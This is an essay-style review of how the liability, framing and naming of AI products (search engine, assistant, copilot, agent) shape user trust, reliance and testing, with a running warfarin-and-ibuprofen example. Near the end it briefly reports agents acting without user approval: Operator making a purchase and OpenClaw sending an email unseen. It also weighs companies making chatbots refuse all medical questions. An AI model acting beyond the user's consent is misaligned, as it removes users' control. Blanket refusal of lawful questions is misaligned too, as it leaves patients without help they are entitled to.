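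In the European Union, the patient could try bringing a claim under the new directive. The slogan is part of the product's presentation and invites medical questions. Even without the slogan, questions about medicines are lawful and easy to predict. A court would also consider the disclaimer as part of the presentation, but the disclaimer could not by itself make the product safe.

The company's best argument is probably that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so the public cannot expect better. This has some force for an obscure drug but much less for such a well-known interaction, where a court could reasonably expect at least a referral to a pharmacist.

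The company's argument also exposes a weakness in the test. If companies keep telling people not to trust chatbots, people may come to expect less, which could lower the standard. The word "entitled" in Article 7 offers some protection, because it lets a court decide what people ought to be able to expect, but how much will depend on the judges.

The AI Act might not help this patient, because Annex III does not cover advice to patients about medicines and a general chatbot may not count as a medical device. The position would be reversed for a chatbot that ranked job applicants. The Act's high-risk duties could eventually apply, but an applicant could not claim under the directive for discrimination alone.

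### Objections from makers, and how far the replies go

Companies object that this approach makes liability hard to predict. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) argues that the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse creates as many questions as it answers, including whose intention defines the purpose. Article 3(12) answers that question by referring to the provider, but the boundary of foreseeable behaviour is indeed vague. Customers face a risk too. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer at the firm William Fry warns of a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. Nicolas expects that courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation under the new liability law.

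Courts have some experience with this standard, because the 1985 directive already required them to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product. Kettle makers, for example, have worked under that rule for decades. But the experience carries over only partly, because a kettle has few foreseeable uses and a chatbot has thousands. A better defence of the standard is that a foreseeable use does not always demand expert performance. A company that foresees medication questions can make its chatbot ask about other drugs, refer the patient to a pharmacist or decline to answer, and any of these is easier than being right every time.

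It can also seem unfair to make a company pay for a use it warned against. If a clear warning appeared beside the answer and the patient took the pills anyway, most people would put some of the blame on the patient. Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault, and unreasonable misuse does not count as foreseeable. The objection is much less persuasive when the chatbot answers the question confidently and the warning is in terms of use that hardly anyone reads. A company that does not want its chatbot used for medicines can do more than disclaim that use.

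A stronger objection is that liability may lead companies to withdraw useful tools. A company's safest response may be to have its chatbot refuse every medical question, which would leave some patients with worse sources or none. Defenders of strict liability can argue that a product isn't worth selling if its revenue can't cover the injuries it causes. That makes sense when the price reflects what the product is worth to its users, but many chatbots are free, and a company may earn almost nothing from an answer that prevents a stroke. If it has to pay in full when an answer causes a stroke, it may withdraw a tool that does more good than harm.

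The directive limits this danger somewhat. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and non-commercial open-source software is exempt. Freeman and colleagues still expect the new rules to bring more claims. Nobody can yet say how many useful functions companies will restrict in response, because the rules do not apply until 9 December.

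## The view that modest framing can make an imperfect system safe to use

Designers reason that people who expect a system to make mistakes will check its work, use it mainly where it does well and be less disappointed when it fails. On this view, honest and modest framing, such as the word "draft" at the top of a pharmacist's screen, is a safety feature, and a company can responsibly sell an imperfect system if it prepares people for the imperfections.

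### An email assistant that was wrong half the time

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) starts from the expectation confirmation model, a marketing theory in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected of a product and what they got. A company can therefore raise satisfaction by improving the product or by lowering expectations.

The researchers tested the second option on an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. In pretests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%. They then tried three ways of preparing people: a gauge showing the 50% figure, example sentences with the assistant's classification of each, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. In a first study with 150 participants, people who saw the gauge expected accuracy about 12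 percentage points lower than people who didn't, though still above 50%.

In a second study, 400 new participants each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both made ten mistakes, but one made eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight. People rated the version with more false alarms about 13 points more accurate, probably because they could ignore a stray highlight but had to schedule a missed meeting by hand.

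Preparation helped only with the version that missed requests. It raised acceptance (a combined score for things like helpfulness, annoyance and willingness to use the assistant) from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction from 3.86 to 4.43. But people did the task no faster or more accurately. Of the three methods, only the slider had a clearly significant effect on acceptance by itself, even though moving it apparently didn't change the assistant's preset mistakes.

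Participants spent about 15 seconds on average looking at this material, so it is a quick way to make people like a poor assistant more. Kocielnik and colleagues caution that their assistant was a casual tool, and that errors matter more in a system such as a medical one.

### The toddler and the trained professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, varied only how they described a chatbot to participants. Participants planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was a bot, but customer-support workers wrote the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive".

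| Average rating on a five-point scale | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try the bot, among 80 other people who only read a description | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People were happier with the bot when it beat their expectations, but mostly when it had been described in extremely modest terms. In a follow-up with five descriptions, willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. The other four descriptions did not differ significantly from one another. The human workers operating the bot were good at the job, so they could easily outperform a toddler. A modestly described system that kept making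 serious mistakes might not get this benefit.

These results give sellers a reason to overpromise. People who never try a product can't be pleasantly surprised by it, so a company that calls its bot a toddler may lose most of its potential customers before the modest description can help. *Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Ammari and Sheehan, 2025) reports interviews with nine early adopters of AI assistants, including the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two heavily promoted gadgets. Marketing hype drew people in, and unmet expectations often led to frustration or abandonment after they had already paid.

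As a compromise, Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a company could advertise its bot as competent and have it lower expectations once the conversation starts, for example by saying it is still learning. Many chatbot companies now do something similar, advertising ambitiously and putting a small warning in the product. But in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that the marketing can suppress the scepticism the warning should raise.

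### Satisfaction, trust and correct use

These experiments mostly measured how people felt about a product rather than whether they used it safely. Satisfaction is how pleased people are with a product, and trust is how far they are inclined to believe it. Correct use is behaviour, and it means acting on the output when it is right and not acting on it when it is wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A patient could enjoy using a chatbot, distrust what it says about medicines and still follow its advice on ibuprofen because the pharmacy is closed.

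Satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to correct use. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing cars in which people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) gave 16 people four versions of an AI search tool that revealed progressively more about its sources and workings. The added information brought people's expectations closer to what they experienced but made them less satisfied. A company that judged these designs by customer ratings would probably drop the more informative ones.

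Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't ensure correct use either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot, and some checked its answers by asking the same chatbot again. People also agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. This fits poorly with Khadpe and colleagues' advice that a warm image is always beneficial, which was based on adoption and cooperation, not on errors.

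Lower trust also does not necessarily lead to more checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check chatbot answers out of routine, largely regardless of how much they trust them. If so, a company that made its users more suspicious might not get them to check answers more often.

### What warnings change

The most direct test of a standard warning found no effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in deliberately ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis, labelled as ChatGPT's. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Those students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

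The title slightly overstates the result. These students gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how a warning would affect patients who believe almost everything a chatbot tells them.

Other experiments suggest that warnings can make people more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. In a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI appropriately. Rejecting good advice along with bad can also be dangerous for a patient.

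In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short medical conversations. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. People trusted accurate advice much more than inaccurate advice, but 36% still agreed with a wrong answer about a headache with visual disturbance. The evidence is fairly weak, because participants only reported what they would do and the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that disclaimers fail because people may stop noticing a warning they see constantly, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

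Even extensive training may not be enough to make an imperfect system safe to use. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may still have helped.

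Statements of uncertainty about a particular answer look more promising than general warnings, though much depends on the format. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

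Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps barely changed agreement, but people clicked on links in only 32% of trials, down from 56%, and ran fewer web searches. One participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. No format improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. The scores should have encouraged people to check the AI's work, but people seem to have partly relied on the scores instead.

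The wording of an uncertainty statement also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement did. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites evidence that uncertainty statements can improve trust, satisfaction and task accuracy together if the statements are reliable. This condition is hard to meet because language models are often confident when they are wrong.

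The best results came from information that helped people find errors. Blanchard and colleagues reported that people caught more mistakes in three kinds of task when they read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

### Whether medical disclaimers have become rarer

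Medical disclaimers in AI answers seem to have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional, or was not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even that model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers on drug safety and interactions, so there was little room for a decline on those questions.

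Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice remains common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models, with firmer wording for more urgent problems. The caution in an answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on the same mental health cases, written in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Many models answered clinicians as a consulting colleague might, but gave lay users hedged, simplified advice.

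The measured rates also vary widely with the task and the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on mammograms fell to zero by its November 2024 version, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back-pain questions, 83% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions with images. Inferring an industry-wide trend from any one test is therefore risky.

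Losing a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" may not matter much. Advice such as "Ask your pharmacist before the next dose" is more useful because it gives the patient something to do. Disclaimers are also a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship to the share that were potentially harmful.

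### When better use reduces harm

Kocielnik's assistant was wrong about half the emails, regardless of how satisfied people were with it. Higher satisfaction did not make the assistant more reliable, because its results were no more consistent and a missed meeting was no less harmful. A modest description can reduce harm only if it leads someone to catch an error before acting on it.

Suppose patients ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines and it gets 50 wrong. A general warning leads them to check 200 of the answers more or less at random, including about ten of the wrong ones. If checking reveals four in five of the errors, patients catch about eight and miss the other 42 or so.

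Now suppose that 30 of the 50 errors fall among 200 questions about herbal supplements and children's medicines, and that a specific warning leads patients to make the same number of checks, but on those questions. Patients then catch 24 errors and 26 get through. The chatbot is still wrong 5% of the time, but far fewer errors go uncaught, with no extra checking. This safety gain is the strongest argument for modest framing.

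However, a company can give a specific warning only if it knows where its system fails. If the system fails at random, like one of the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' example, the company can only tell people to check everything. Modest framing therefore works best for systems that fail predictably, and predictability is already part of reliability.

People who receive the warning must also be able to act on it. A patient can ask a pharmacist about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, but may have nobody to ask at night. A patient who checks every answer also gains little from the chatbot. If an agent orders both drugs by itself, the patient can't act on a warning that it makes mistakes until the package arrives.

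## Whether names and descriptions change what people believe and do

A modest name can make a product safer, and a grand one more dangerous, only if names affect the people who use it. Researchers have tested this repeatedly but measured different things. Some asked people what they believed about a system, and others asked what they would do with it. Fewer observed what people actually did, and very few checked whether the result was better.

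### Five names for one kind of driving system

The simplest test of a name by itself comes from cars. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five systems then on sale. All five were SAE Level 2, meaning they steered and controlled speed under the driver's constant supervision. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names, chosen at random (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). The drivers heard only the names, without brands or descriptions of what the systems did (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

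In a survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". The figure was 33% for "ProPilot Assist", 27% for both "Super Cruise" and "Driving Assistant Plus", and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist". "Autopilot" also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour in the survey, including texting and reading a book. Six percent of drivers thought a nap would be fine with "Autopilot" on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

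The names also led people to be too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Tesla's manual, by contrast, described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. Drivers who knew only the names therefore mistook which of the two allowed hands-free driving.

This is good evidence about what people believe, since the researchers assigned the names at random and told people nothing else about the systems. It doesn't show how people drive, because few of the respondents had used such a system, and someone who says on the telephone that something sounds safe may not do it at 110 kilometres an hour. "Autopilot" was also a famous name by 2018, so some people were probably responding to Tesla's reputation as well as to the word.

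### "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence"

Giving a system a more impressive name doesn't always make people trust it more. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that varied only the term for a decision-making system.

In the first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it suggested to them. They thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "decision support system". "Decision support system" is the closest of these to "copilot", because it implies that somebody else makes the decision. The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including reading X-rays and making medical diagnoses. The term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that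 comparing any machine with a human may have led people to ignore what kind of machine it was.

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or a system made a decision about an employee. The decision was either which factory machinery he should check or how well he had handled customers' calls. People considered an "algorithm" fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more, although the first experiment had found that "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable. The term made no detectable difference to answers on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. The effects also depended on the task. A "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for judging the calls and the least favourable for assigning the maintenance work.

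A company can't expect a trusted word to work for every product. The evidence is fairly weak, because fairness and trust were each measured with a single question about an imaginary system.

The experiment is more troubling for researchers than for companies, because two teams could study the same system, use different terms for it and reach conflicting conclusions about whether people trust it. Part of the experiment repeated an earlier study comparing trust in human managers and in algorithms. When the task was assigning work, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager under four of the six terms, but not when it was called a "computer program" or a "robot".

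### Overselling and underselling the same model

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that measured belief, behaviour and results together. Each of 162 people worked with one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Before starting, participants saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third saw the page for a better model from the same family, and the rest saw the page for a worse one.

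| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (out of 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, and the bigger the mismatch had been, the more the ratings moved. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, their main tests concern how far the ratings moved, not the size of the remaining gap, so it is less certain that some of the gap remained than that it shrank.

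The description also seemed to affect how people worked, mostly on the initials task. Oversold participants sent more messages than undersold participants, but shorter ones. They tended to give orders, while the undersold group treated the exchange more like a collaboration. The oversold group also copied more from the model. Their final phrases scored 0.32 for similarity to the model's suggestions, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group, on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

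A problem with this comparison is that the two groups also differed in the quality of the models they used. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group used a bottom-tier model, while two thirds of the undersold group used a top-tier one. People using a weak model may well send more short requests, whatever they have read about it. The copying is harder to explain this way, since a weak model's jokes are presumably less worth copying.

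Finally, GPT-5 scored the finished work. Better models led to better work, but the description had no significant effect. The scores were noisy, and they matched human ratings only about as well as the human ratings matched one another, which was not very well. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up, since the scores did differ between models. In an earlier experiment, the label "AI-assisted" similarly raised expectations without improving performance.

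The quality of the work did not predict how people's ratings changed either. Ratings went up when people felt that the model had met their expectations and when they had become more confident in working with it. Some connection between these answers is unsurprising, since the same people gave them all on questionnaires in the same session. The lack of a link with quality is more interesting, because companies and public leaderboards use people's ratings to compare models. If those ratings partly reflect the sales page, a better sales page can raise a product's score without any improvement in the product.

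Descriptions can still cause harm even though the work came out the same in these tasks, where the model writes a draft however much the person trusts it. When a patient asks about ibuprofen and warfarin, the outcome depends on whether the patient accepts the answer or checks it, so a change in trust can directly cause harm. Morabito and colleagues also draw this distinction. Their study varied how capable the model was said to be, but not its role. Everyone used the same chat window, and nobody thought they were using a search engine or an agent.

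### Why the toddler got better reviews

In a 2020 experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, people who had read that a chatbot resembled a toddler ended up liking it more than people who expected it to resemble a trained professional. Morabito and colleagues found that people rated a model somewhat lower when it had been undersold, even after they had used it. These findings seem to conflict on whether it helps to describe a system modestly.

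The results are closer than they look, because in both experiments people raised their opinion of a system that performed better than its description suggested. The increase was large enough to put the modestly described system ahead in 2020, but not in 2026.

One likely reason is how far performance differed from the description. The human workers behind the 2020 "chatbot" easily outdid a toddler. An engineer would see a large gap between GPT-5 and a page describing GPT-3.5, but the gap is much less obvious to someone making up phrases from the letters C, R, T and W. With no clear way to tell good work from mediocre, people probably relied on the description.

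The descriptions also differed in how factual they seemed. No one takes "toddler" as a factual claim about software, so one good reply is enough to dispel it, but a release year and a set of scores look like facts, and people may go on believing them even after the system does better than expected. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, but they suggest that a company will gain little from underselling unless its product is plainly better than the description, so underselling would do little for a company whose product makes too many mistakes.

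### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to testing roles. They showed 470 people either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and ending. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

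People who saw the companion video gave an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the capacities mentioned in the video. But these viewers did not trust the models' output more. Their average trust rating was 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video, and the other groups fell in between. A company that wants people to believe its product's answers might do better to call it a "tool" than a "companion".

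Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that visitors could dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

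The videos again changed people's beliefs about language models but had almost no overall effect on how much people relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups' averages ranged only from 74.4% to 76.6%. This is some of the best evidence available on what people do after hearing a description.

The one exception involved responses that contradicted themselves. These lowered agreement from 85% to 62% across all participants. Among those who had seen the machine video, agreement fell from 87% to 57%, a significantly steeper drop. This supports the idea that a plain, unflattering description can make people more alert.

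The support is limited, though, because a contradiction is easy to see and most wrong answers don't contain one. People in the experiment were bad at spotting errors in general. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The machine group would probably have accepted a fluent, consistent but wrong answer about warfarin as readily as anyone else. The machine video also explained how a language model produces text, so the group's extra alertness may have come from that explanation and not from the word "machine". If so, changing only a product's name would help less than explaining how it works.

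In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to supply the description themselves, collecting about 12,000 endings to the sentence "AI is like..." between May 2023 and August 2024. About 9% of the answers compared AI to a search engine and 8% to an assistant. The search-engine comparison became less common over that time, and the assistant comparison became more common. Comparisons to a search engine tended to make AI sound competent but not very warm, while comparisons to a friend made it sound warmer and less competent.

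People who compared AI to an assistant, a friend or a teacher also tended to trust it more. That seems to conflict with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the companion video produced the lowest trust. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause. Chen and colleagues' experiment assigned people at random, so it is better evidence of what a company would achieve by choosing the word itself. The comparisons also explained little of the variation in trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and use of AI accounted for about 12% of it, and adding the type of comparison explained only another three percentage points.

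### When the interface or the action sets the role

Companies also convey a system's role through its interface. In the product-search experiment by Liu and colleagues, business students imagined buying noise-cancelling headphones and saw the same products presented as keyword search results, an AI summary or a chatbot conversation. In the keyword group, 17% saw the system as an advisor, compared with 31% in the chatbot group. Nearly half of the keyword group saw it mainly as a tool, compared with about a fifth of the chatbot group.

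The interface affected what people thought the system was for, but the evidence that this changed how they judged it is weaker, since only two of Liu and colleagues' twelve comparisons were significant. The students looked at static pictures of an interface, and the study recorded what they said they would buy, not whether they chose good headphones.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people tried two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on simple tasks of the kind that companies advertise. Most of them managed the tasks and came away impressed, but the agents' abilities often differed from what they had imagined. No group used the same software under another name, so the study can't show whether the word "agent", the advertising or the software itself caused the mismatch.

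Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use one agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. OpenClaw is a free program that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, browse the web and send messages. For four of the tasks, the students rated their trust between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting between 2.40 and 2.85. For the other, emailing a professor, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

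The researchers classed checking which file to submit for a grade as the highest-stakes task, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version. But it had the lowest demand for approval, probably because the agent only gave advice and the student would still have to submit the file.

The product and its name stayed the same throughout, so labels can't explain why the students wanted more control over one task than the others. They seem to have reacted to what the system did, particularly an action they could not undo and somebody else would see. This fits the view that a system's function should set the standard it is held to. However, the students also rated the email as the agent's least successful task, at 3.70 out of 5 against at least 4.30 for the others, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. The ratings are also opinions, and the study does not show that students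 who wanted to approve an email would have caught a mistake in it.

### Whether experience erases the effect of a description

In the short experiments, using a product weakened the effect of how it had been described, and the oversold and undersold groups moved towards each other after three tasks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion or tool video credited language models with less reasoning and knowledge if they had worked through Theta's answers before giving their ratings. But Theta was wrong half the time, and most real products give their users far fewer chances to notice a problem, so a product's name may still matter after the sale.

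*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems from the earlier survey of names. The trade publication Carrier Management reports how many felt comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, from the name alone | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving | What the design allows |
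|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% | Hands on the wheel |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | 12% | Hands on the wheel |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% | Hands off for long periods |

Super Cruise had the least suggestive name of the three but the most relaxed users, probably because of its design. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. That feature seems to have influenced these drivers more than the name did.

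The name may still have had some effect. Both Autopilot and ProPilot Assist require hands on the wheel, yet Autopilot's users were more than three times as likely to be comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Tesla's reputation, the system's performance and the kind of person who buys a Tesla could each explain the difference too. The two surveys also asked different questions, so the percentages in the table show that the systems ranked differently, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

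Experience did not make drivers more careful, either. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things, such as eating or texting, with the system on than when driving unaided. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study that recorded what drivers did. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. The sample was tiny, and the researchers did not vary the system's name. Still, these drivers did not stay attentive even though the name includes the word "assist".

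Using a product can correct a false impression of how clever or friendly it is, since every conversation gives some evidence about that. Use is much less effective at correcting a false impression of how often the product goes wrong, because failures are rare. The medicines chatbot described earlier gets 5% of its answers wrong. If its errors are independent, a patient who asks ten questions has about a 60% chance of getting ten correct answers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Most patients who did would reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable. Some who got a wrong answer may conclude the same, because they didn't recognise the error.

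Training can help, but mostly with what it teaches. The 2019 IIHS article also describes a test in which 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said whether its driving aids were active. Half had first learned what the dashboard icons meant. Many of the trained people could tell when the lane-centring had stopped working, while most of the untrained people struggled to. But the trained group often couldn't explain why it had stopped, and most people in both groups were confused when the car failed to detect a vehicle that was still out of range.

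### An experiment on the four names

None of these studies compares the names "search engine", "assistant", "copilot" and "agent" on one unchanged system. Langer and colleagues changed the words, but the system was imaginary. Morabito and colleagues used real models and changed their supposed quality. Liu and colleagues changed the role by changing the screen, which also changed how people received the information.

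A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could save one model's answers to 20 questions about medicines, including five wrong ones, and show every participant the same answers on the same screen. Only the product's name and a one-sentence description of its role would differ. Before starting, participants would estimate how many answers would be right. For each answer, they would then decide whether to act on it, reject it or check it first. They could check by following links to sources or pressing a button to ask a pharmacist, which would take some time.

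The main measure would be the share of wrong answers that people acted on. The researchers would also have to count the correct answers that people rejected, because otherwise a name that made people distrust every answer would look like a success. A repeat session a month later could show whether any difference lasted.

The experiment would need about 1,400 people, or roughly 350 for each of the four names, if each person saw one wrong answer. This assumes that 40% of participants would act on a wrong answer from an "assistant" and 30% on the same answer from a "copilot", and that the experiment should have the usual 80% probability of detecting that difference. Showing everyone five wrong answers would reduce the number of people needed, but not to a fifth, because people who are careful with one answer tend to be careful with the others. Morabito and colleagues had 54 people for each type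 of description.

A second version should change the function as well as the name. Half the participants would approve each order for medicines before it went through, and the other half would find that the system had already placed it. Within each half, some people would have been using a system called a "copilot" and others one called an "agent". This would mirror Utah's prescription pilot, where the state can keep the same description when physician approval starts or stops.

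If the number of wrong orders depended on the approval step and hardly at all on the name, regulators would have good reason to ignore the name and ask who approves what. If people using the "copilot" acted on fewer wrong answers and still accepted the right ones, the company could fairly count the name as a small safety measure. If the name changed only how many answers they expected to be right, the company would have lowered expectations without reducing the number of patients who acted on the system's mistakes.

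## How the frame decides what gets tested

The same model can do well in tests as a search engine and badly in tests as an agent, because testers measure different things in each role. Most of the usual measures suit the products that researchers devised them for. They work less well when a product takes on a new role but testers keep using the old test, or when a company can choose the role in which its product looks best.

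### The usual measures and what they leave out

Testers mostly score a search engine on how well it ranks pages. A common measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Assessors grade each page for relevance, for instance from 0 to 3. The tester multiplies each grade by a weight that shrinks down the list, 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for the first result, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The tester then adds up the weighted grades and divides the total by the score of the best possible order.

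Suppose a search for "ibuprofen with warfarin" returns a useless page (graded 0), then an excellent hospital page (3), then a passable one (1). The weighted total is 2.39. The best order would start with the hospital page and score 3.63, so the nDCG is about 0.66.

A search engine fails mainly by ranking bad pages above good ones, and this measure captures that. But a misleading page about warfarin can be highly relevant, and an engine that perfectly orders a few poor pages still scores 1. The measure also doesn't cover what the patient concludes from the pages.

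An answer engine can rank its sources perfectly and then misreport them, so testers also have to check whether the written answer is accurate and whether the cited pages support it. Some tests cover only part of this. The company Vectara, for example, ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarising a document that the tester supplies, so a faithful summary of an inaccurate web page would pass. On 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

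Developers often judge assistants by preference ratings, in which people see two answers and pick the one they like better. That makes sense for a birthday speech, where the user's taste matters most. But a patient comparing two answers about warfarin can't see that the friendlier one leaves out the warning signs of bleeding. Morabito and colleagues found that ratings also depend partly on how a company describes its model.

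Companies tend to judge copilots by how many suggestions users accept and how much time they save. Suppose a copilot drafts 100 replies for a pharmacist and five are dangerous. A pharmacist who catches all five accepts 95% of the drafts, while one who approves everything unread accepts 100% and finishes sooner. The copilot looks better on both measures when the careless pharmacist uses it. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate in Utah has the same weakness, since the figure alone doesn't show how closely the physicians looked.

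Testers usually measure agents by the share of tasks they complete. They typically check the end result, such as whether the agent changed the right booking, and may miss what else it did along the way. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test that checked only whether the item arrived could count that as a success.

### What audits of AI search and news answers have found

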